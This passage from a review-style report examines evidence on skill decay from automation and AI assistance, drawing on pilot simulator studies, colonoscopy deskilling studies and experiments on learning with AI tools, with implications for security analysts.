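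Another result complicates the usual claim that procedures fade quickly. Arthur and colleagues expected people to forget fixed sequences, such as a preflight check, faster than open-ended tasks, such as steering or problem solving. They found the reverse, with a loss of 0.71 for fixed sequences and 1.04 for open-ended tasks. They suspected that the mix of studies explained this, because 85 of the 120 results for open-ended tasks came from cognitive tasks. The meta-analysis supports a difference between cognitive and physical tasks better than it supports any finer ranking.

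People also lost more than twice as much skill when they were later tested under different conditions from those they had trained in. Only four results involved such a change, but a novel attack would also change the conditions.

About 88% of the data came from laboratories. Other summaries differ on the role of time. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, gives a much smaller average loss of 0.38 and shows no clear linear relationship with the length of disuse. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, shows a steady decline. It estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. These estimates apply to skills with a physical component, such as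 a medical procedure, and not to pure judgement.

In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation based on almost the same number of results, Tatel (2023) estimated that the initial gains disappear entirely within one to two and a half years. Tatel also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

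### A forgetting curve

A simple equation can show what such rates would mean for someone who practises and someone who doesn't:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is a person's skill at the end of training, t is the time since they last practised, and R(t) is the skill they have left. The constant e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) is the forgetting rate. The person loses the same proportion of their remaining skill each month, so the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens.

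The following example is hypothetical. Suppose training takes an analyst from 0 to 100 points of skill at investigating alerts without AI, and half of that would disappear in 6.5 months without practice. That makes λ about 0.107 per month. The table shows the analyst's skill with no practice and with one practice session a month. The monthly practice figures show skill just before each session, when it is lowest.

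| Months since training | No practice | Monthly practice that restores everything lost | Monthly practice that restores half of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 53 | 90 | 82 |
| 12 | 28 | 90 | 82 |

Even the less effective sessions keep the analyst above 80 points, because each one comes before the analyst has lost much skill. The size of the benefit depends on the assumed rate of loss and the shape of the curve. The two large analyses described above fitted a steady monthly loss. If the analyst lost the same number of points every month, with half gone after 6.5 months, only about 8 points would remain after a year without practice. The example also assumes that the analyst stops investigating altogether. Someone who still reads the evidence behind some of the AI's verdicts would presumably forget more slowly.

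### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Airline pilots rarely stop flying for months, but they spend most of each flight supervising automation. An autopilot moves the controls and an autothrottle sets engine power. A flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed, so a pilot flying by hand can follow them. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one point to the next. Another system monitors the instruments and alerts the pilots to faults.

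*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested what pilots could still do without cockpit automation. The participants were seven captains and nine first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and had an average of 17,844 hours of flying experience. They spent about five hours in a 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

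The researchers first tested hand-eye skills. Pilots followed a route supplied by the flight management computer with the autopilot on, by hand with the flight director, or by hand without it. To save time, the researchers had pilots use the autopilot only during the arrival, the first of three phases. The last phase was a missed approach, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The table shows the percentage of assignments on which pilots made a significant error, such as straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

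| Phase and error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: alignment with runway | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: descent path | – | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | – | 6% | 13% |
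| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0% | 6% |

The level of automation made no statistically significant difference during the arrival or the approach, but it did affect speed in the missed approach, the busiest phase. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' scanning and control skills were rusty but mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off.

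The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All had learned this in their early training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune a beacon and fifteen could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on their charts, and three went below the minimum altitude. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

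Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the fault warnings and made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was. When the altimeter on the pilot's side lagged, 69% of pilots checked the other altimeters, 81% diagnosed the fault and 75% strayed from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, only 56% diagnosed the fault. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots identified the problem, but 15 also came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

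Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. A security team that rehearses only known attacks could have the same difficulty with a novel one.

The experiment also measured how often pilots' thoughts wandered. About every two minutes, a researcher asked whether the pilot was thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally or something else. With the autopilot on, pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7% without it. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) mentions a companion study from the same sessions, in which pilots' minds sometimes drifted during quiet periods that automation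 was supposed to free for planning.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Mind wandering was not significantly correlated with hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills unless they mentally follow what the computer is doing.

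That explanation fits the evidence on mental rehearsal, but the experiment can't confirm it. The researchers tested each pilot once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand. They inferred a decline in skill from the mistakes they measured, but pilots in the 1970s might have made some of the same mistakes. Pilots whose minds wandered during the test may also have navigated badly because they weren't paying attention, whether or not their skill had declined.

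The pilots' manual skills may have held up better than their cognitive skills partly because they still used them. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off, whereas none practised navigation by radio beacon. The two kinds of task may also have differed in difficulty.

### Evidence that hand-flying fades as well

Other researchers have found more decline in the physical skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the ideal path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked pilots' manual performance to how much they had flown by hand very recently.

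The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated from the intended path, which can reveal a decline long before it causes a serious mistake. The pilots in the Casner experiment also all flew the 747, a long-haul aircraft, so there was no short-haul group to compare them with.

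Leonidov (2025) takes a stronger view of the danger in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, which reviews 73 incidents and accidents between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them (56%), the reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's condition or incorrect control movements as contributing factors. These figures show that handling matters when things go wrong, but they don't separate atrophy from other causes of error, such as a skilled pilot pulling the wrong way out of fright.

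Leonidov also uses the forgetting curve above to work out how often pilots should train. For cognitive skills, Leonidov assumes a 30% decline over four months without practice and attributes the figure to the 747 experiment, which did not measure change over time and reported no such figure. The proposed training intervals may still be sensible, but the equation makes the pilot data behind them look stronger than they are.

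### Why people do not notice the loss

Someone who gives up a skill completely knows they are out of practice, but AI can hide this, as in Macnamara and colleagues' example of the surgeon whose operations keep going well. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI assistant may have stopped doing some of the mental work, such as telling apart similar-looking abnormalities, without feeling that anything has changed. People may also believe they considered every possibility when they considered only those the AI raised.

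Macnamara and colleagues' paper is theoretical and presents no new data. When they wrote it, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. The nearest experimental evidence is about how well people can predict their own forgetting.

In *When AI Takes Over*, Dinerstein (2025) describes a series of experiments from the paper *(Inaccurate) Beliefs about Skill Decay*. Online participants learned to translate Latin, predict the output of computer code or trace a line with a mouse whose directions were reversed. They then took a break of one to three weeks. Before the second test, they predicted how well they would do.

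People expected their skills to decline over the break but underestimated by how much. On average, they predicted 72% of the actual decline in tracing, but only 47% in Latin and 41% in coding, the two mental skills. Older participants lost more skill and were less aware of the loss.

In another experiment, people made one prediction straight after training and a second just before the retest two weeks later. The second was better but still underestimated the loss by 36%. A separate group then predicted other people's decline more accurately, which suggests that pride accounts for part of the error. This group still expected too little forgetting, so pride can't be the only cause. People who forecast their own scores also relied too heavily on their best performance and hardly considered their age.

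These participants had only just learned the tasks and had no professional stake in them. Experts with years of experience may forget more slowly and judge more accurately how much they have lost. But the participants knew they had stopped practising, while an analyst who approves an AI's verdicts all day may think that counts as practice. Nobody in these experiments used an AI assistant, so we can only guess how these two differences balance out.

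### From the cockpit to the AI recommendation

The 747 pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though the autopilot had taken over that task. They struggled more with tracking the aircraft's position, deciding on the next step and recognising failures, which the flight management computer and fault warnings had taken over. AI recommendations are closer to these systems than to the autopilot, which is a common comparison for AI tools. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to cause greater skill loss than older automation because AI takes over more of an expert's reasoning.

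Analysts may also be in a weaker position than pilots. The pilots had thousands of hours of experience, whereas analysts at the university centre qualified to use the Companion after six months. Pilots who drift off course usually find out within minutes, but a missed attack stays unnoticed among closed tickets, so even an analyst who investigates alerts by hand may learn little from doing so.

There are also good reasons to expect less harm than the pilots' results suggest. A flight management computer navigates without asking the pilot to make each decision, whereas an AI recommendation leaves the decision to a person, who can study the evidence and form a view before reading it. Cash and colleagues stress that the effect on skill depends on this choice, because asking AI for a hint preserves far more of the mental work than accepting its answer. Parasuraman's experiments give some reason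 to doubt that busy analysts will do that work themselves.

An analyst who has forgotten a search command can look it up in a minute, whereas a pilot close to a stall has seconds to remember what to do. Forgetting what suspicious activity looks like is more serious, because nothing prompts the analyst to search. An analyst who uses the time saved by AI to hunt for intruders might get more practice at judgement than before.

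The pilots' experience makes it plausible that analysts would lose judgement before routine technical skills, but it doesn't show how much they would lose or how soon. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same professionals' unaided performance before and after an AI tool was introduced, as a team studying colonoscopy has tried to do.

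## Whether experienced clinicians lose skill after using AI

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have measured experienced professionals' unaided performance before and after they used AI. A doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancerous if left in place. The doctor looks for polyps mostly while slowly withdrawing the camera.

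Many hospitals already record each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This standard measure depends partly on the patients, since men and older people have more adenomas, but higher rates are also associated with better cancer prevention.

During a colonoscopy, the AI analyses the video and marks suspected polyps on the screen. The doctor decides whether to look more closely, and may take the absence of a mark to mean that there is nothing to see. Staff can switch the AI off without changing the rest of the procedure, so unaided performance is easy to measure. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mainly through adenomas smaller than 10 mm.

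### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on some days and off on others, so their doctors kept doing many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

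The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). If the patients were comparable, about six in every hundred had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

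After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 0.69. This means the odds of detection, the number of colonoscopies that found an adenoma divided by the number that did not, had fallen by 31%. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.53 to 0.89, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

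Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

The fall was very uneven, though. The rate for the five women doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, lost 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with high rates had more room to fall. They also mention regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores, partly due to luck, tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

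### Objections and replies

The patients seen before and after AI was introduced were different people, which Zhou (2025) considers a major concern in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The later group included more men (45.4%, compared with 38.0%), received more sedation and was slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62). Budzyń and colleagues reply that more men and more sedation should have raised the detection rate, and that their adjustment barely changed the result. But younger patients have fewer adenomas, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from everyone else. The reason for the colonoscopy was also missing from the records in 37% of cases.

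The number of colonoscopies at the centres also rose, from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the result.

A busier doctor might withdraw the camera faster and find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Zhou points out that the study did not report withdrawal times, which can strongly affect detection. The researchers had no data on them and list this as a limitation, so faster withdrawal remains a possible explanation.

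Detection rates in the procedures done with AI make a change in patients or working conditions more plausible. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking how each trial worked. A simpler possibility is that the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time, either of which would lower detection with and without AI.

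Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that the study's secondary measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is similar to the proportional drop in the detection rate, but the number varies so much between patients that the fall could be due to chance. This measure therefore hardly counts against the main finding.

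The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. Perhaps even an inattentive doctor notices most of these. If so, the doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, and the harm to patients was less than the six-point fall suggests.

Three months is also a short time. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, said in an article in The Hospitalist that his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. That is a good reason to interpret individual doctors' results cautiously, as Budzyń and colleagues also advise, but the main comparison combines 1,443 procedures.

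The researchers defended the short period by saying that it left less time for other things to change, and that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. This is a reasonable response to concerns about other changes, but it also makes skill atrophy a less likely explanation. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, averaging 34 each in the later period compared with 42 in the earlier one, so lack of practice can hardly explain why people with decades of experience found adenomas in a fifth fewer patients.

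Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in the article that also quotes Bhuta, that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in December 2025, when they and their colleague Yuichi Mori replied in the journal to letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect was genuine.

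### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

Mori also worked on a more direct test, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

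| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI, but Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03 between the first and last phases, or practically no change. Their unadjusted rate in the last phase was 36.3%, which would mean they kept half of the gain, but it was that high mostly because doctors with lower rates did few of the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in that phase. Weighting each doctor's final rate by the number of colonoscopies they did in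 the first phase gives a group rate of about 30%.

The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly either. Three of them found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, and three found them more often. Pedersen and colleagues report seeing no gain or loss of skill after the AI was gone.

These results do not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the unadjusted odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A detection rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283/0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76 gives odds of 0.300, or a rate of about 23%. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, to a rise to about 31%.

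The trial was also too small for its purpose. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%. The standard formula for comparing two percentages, with the same error rates, gives almost 1,400.

The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who take little notice of an AI's marks have little opportunity to become dependent on them. The trial is therefore evidence that doctors can work alongside AI for a few months without getting worse, but it is weaker evidence about doctors who rely on AI heavily.

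### Why the two studies might disagree

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | Analysis of existing records | Trial planned in advance |
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided work after AI arrived | On AI-free days, between days with AI | After AI use had ended |
| Measure | At least one adenoma of any size, or a cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as estimated by the doctor |
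| Experienced doctors' rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Unadjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

A modest decline would fit both intervals, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. The difference in measures could also matter. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not detect a decline that affected only those. It includes some polyps that are not adenomas, and doctors estimate the sizes themselves, so a habit of rounding up could raise the rate.

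Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never received AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that without one, the Polish study's before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. The Norwegian study has the same limitation, since improvement with experience could have hidden a loss caused by AI, especially among the less experienced doctors.

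Pedersen and colleagues favour timing as the explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm might disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial could easily have missed a brief decline, because its last phase averaged results over many colonoscopies, during which the doctors were again practising without AI.

A Japanese study casts doubt on whether alternating between AI and unaided work is enough to cause a decline in skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies performed by 53 doctors over three years, with AI used in half of the procedures. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had started with high rates kept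 improving.

This study also has weaknesses. It covered one centre, did not assign patients at random, and had developers of the AI system on its team. Doctors could also have improved over the three years for other reasons. The researchers matched patients examined with and without AI on known characteristics, but doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of those examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team attributed this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. Such differences could also have affected the detection rates.

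### Lost skill or lower attention

If the Polish doctors did get worse, they might have become less able to recognise adenomas or might have looked less carefully. Most proposed explanations are of the second kind. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who over-rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI during colonoscopy, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Bhuta compared the effect to a driver paying less attention in a self-driving car.

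The Polish doctors may have become less attentive, like the participants in Parasuraman's 1993 experiment who kept neglecting the gauges after the computer stopped monitoring them. Nothing in these results suggests that the doctors had forgotten what an adenoma looks like. However, they could see whether the AI was on, so if attention was the problem, knowing that they were working without it did not fully restore their attention.

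In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues propose a more favourable explanation, "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the unaided skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Their explanation remains conjecture because the Polish study did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else.

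Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work both with and without AI, in random order. A trial would also have to test recognition separately from searching to distinguish lost skill from lower attention. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, so that changes in patients and workload affected both groups alike. Before and after that year, every doctor would take two tests without AI.

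In one test, the doctors would watch short clips in which a circle marks a spot on the bowel wall, and say whether the spot is an adenoma. Because the circle removes the need to search, if the AI group's scores fell relative to the other group's, they would have become worse at recognition. In the other test, the doctors would examine ordinary patients while researchers recorded their eye movements and withdrawal times. A second doctor would repeat the examination to find what the first had missed. Doctors who still recognised the circled adenomas but missed more in patients would have a problem with searching.

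Searching thoroughly is partly a skill, so the trial would also need to separate lost skill from lower attention. Before randomly chosen examinations, the researchers would remind doctors that they had no AI assistance and offer a reward for finding every adenoma. If the extra misses disappeared at once, lower attention would be the likely cause. If doctors tried harder but still searched badly, and improved only after weeks of unaided work, they would probably have lost skill.

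### Other experienced professionals

The evidence for other experienced professionals is much thinner. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes clinicians who used an AI tool to plan radiation treatment. During a workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists", the specialists who work out radiation doses, to make a plan from scratch without the tool. The researchers took the results as a sign that the dosimetrists had lost some sharpness, but the exercise was informal and involved so few people that it is little more than an anecdote.

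*Automation bias in action* (2026) reports that people reading mammograms performed worse when the AI missed a cancer. They still had the AI's opinion, so this is evidence of over-reliance and does not show how well they would have read the images alone. For sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) states that there is no direct evidence of skill loss. Sánchez searched for studies of AI in diagnosis up to August 2026. The review's only evidence on unaided performance after AI use is the Polish study, and it does not discuss the Norwegian trial, which had appeared in June.

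Doctors elsewhere may get far less unaided practice than those in Poland. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (American Gastroenterological Association, 2026) describes a survey of 124 doctors in the US health system for military veterans. About three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about over-reliance. Turning the AI off for these doctors after several years of such use would test for skill atrophy much better than three months of alternating days.

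## People who never acquire the skill

The Polish doctors had each done thousands of colonoscopies before they first used AI. A doctor or security analyst who starts work now may have AI from the first day and never learn the skill, whereas atrophy is the loss of a skill someone already has.

Never acquiring a skill may be a more serious problem than losing one, because there is no earlier skill for practice to restore. The gap is also harder to detect. Researchers could compare the Polish doctors with their own earlier results, but a newcomer has none, and someone who does better each month with AI seems to be learning. An employer would have to compare newcomers with similar people who trained without the tool, which is impossible once everyone uses it. Newcomers also eventually replace the experienced staff, as Bainbridge warned about later generations of plant operators.

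### Three experiments that took the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

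The second experiment repeated the first with better controls. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
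| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment is not reliable. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group kept its own. This could account for the whole gap, because both groups would have averaged about 55% if all the excluded people had stayed in and solved none of the final problems.

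Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed the second experiment to avoid it. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it at the same point, so that both groups lost something from the screen.

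The gap shrank to six points, or about a fifth of a problem out of three. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and the gap was seven points among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The best of the three experiments thus supports the claim that people do worse after using AI, but gives little support to the claim that they give up more. The reading experiment supports both claims, but it had far fewer people and screened them with only one question.

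Afterwards, the AI users in the second experiment reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers had solved 65% of the final problems, and the 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications had solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap may reflect differences in ability or interest between the two groups, rather than hints protecting a skill or answers damaging it.

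The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, who had also worked without AI, solved 77%. Most of that gap probably arose because people who choose to ignore an assistant already differed from the control group. The groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems, but such a short test is a poor guide to how people will cope with harder ones.

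The AI users more likely missed a warm-up than forgot how to do fractions. Most adults learned fractions at school, and a session of about 15 minutes can hardly have erased that knowledge. The final problems came immediately after people lost access to the AI, and one of the fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared earlier. People who had worked it out a few minutes before therefore had an advantage over people who had copied the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel harder.

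Either effect could disappear by the next morning. It could also build up, since an analyst who lets AI settle 30 alerts a day misses more than 6,000 chances to practise in a year. Liu and colleagues say they don't know which happens. Their experiments suggest that failure to acquire a skill might begin with people learning less from a problem when AI solves it for them. They are weaker evidence about the effects of relying on AI for years.

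### Learning mathematics and programming

A school experiment comes closer to real learning, because the students were still being taught the material and their scores counted towards their grades. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat assistant much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was told to give hints without revealing the answer.

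Students with a textbook and no AI averaged 28 out of 100 on the practice problems and 32 on the exam. Those with GPT Base scored 14 points (48%) higher in practice but 5 points (17%) lower on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor scored 36 points (127%) higher in practice and about the same as the textbook group on the exam, so the restricted tutor avoided the harm but did not improve learning.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives more detail on why GPT Base did harm. Its answers to the practice problems were right only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students mistakes. The researchers think the main reason was that students used it as a "crutch", since the message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" The evidence for this explanation is moderate, because for problems that GPT Base always got right, the researchers estimate a fall of 3.5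 points on the exam, which could be due to chance. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so repeating the experiment with them would show more clearly how copying correct answers affects learning.

Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, although they had. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. Both groups could judge only by their practice scores, which the AI had raised.

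Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something close to on-the-job learning. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All then took a quiz without AI.

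The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The AI group saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors while they worked and had to resolve them alone, and the researchers think this is how they learned to find and explain errors. A security analyst needs a similar ability to work out why an AI's verdict is wrong.

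Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
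| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI and worked slightly faster. But participants chose how to use the AI, and groups of two to seven people are too small to rank. The researchers do not claim that these patterns of use caused the scores. They also tested people a few minutes after the task, so the engineers with low scores might have caught up after a week of using Trio.

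In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information scientist Kevin Crowston says such workers are "borrowing skills from the AI". They can perform well without developing the skills themselves.

### Studies in which AI did no harm

In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny and colleagues (2024) had participants play a game that required a series of decisions and gave them AI help at different points. The help improved their play while they had it, and taking it away did not leave them worse off than if they had never had it. They conclude that for some kinds of task, people can have assistance without becoming dependent on it. The participants gained no lasting benefit either, much like the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial.

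The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from an experiment with 211 American undergraduates. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave them up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 56.3%. A week later, again without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Contractor and Reyes note that two other studies of retention also found gains, one in writing cover letters, tested after a day, and the other in modifying computer code, tested after a week.

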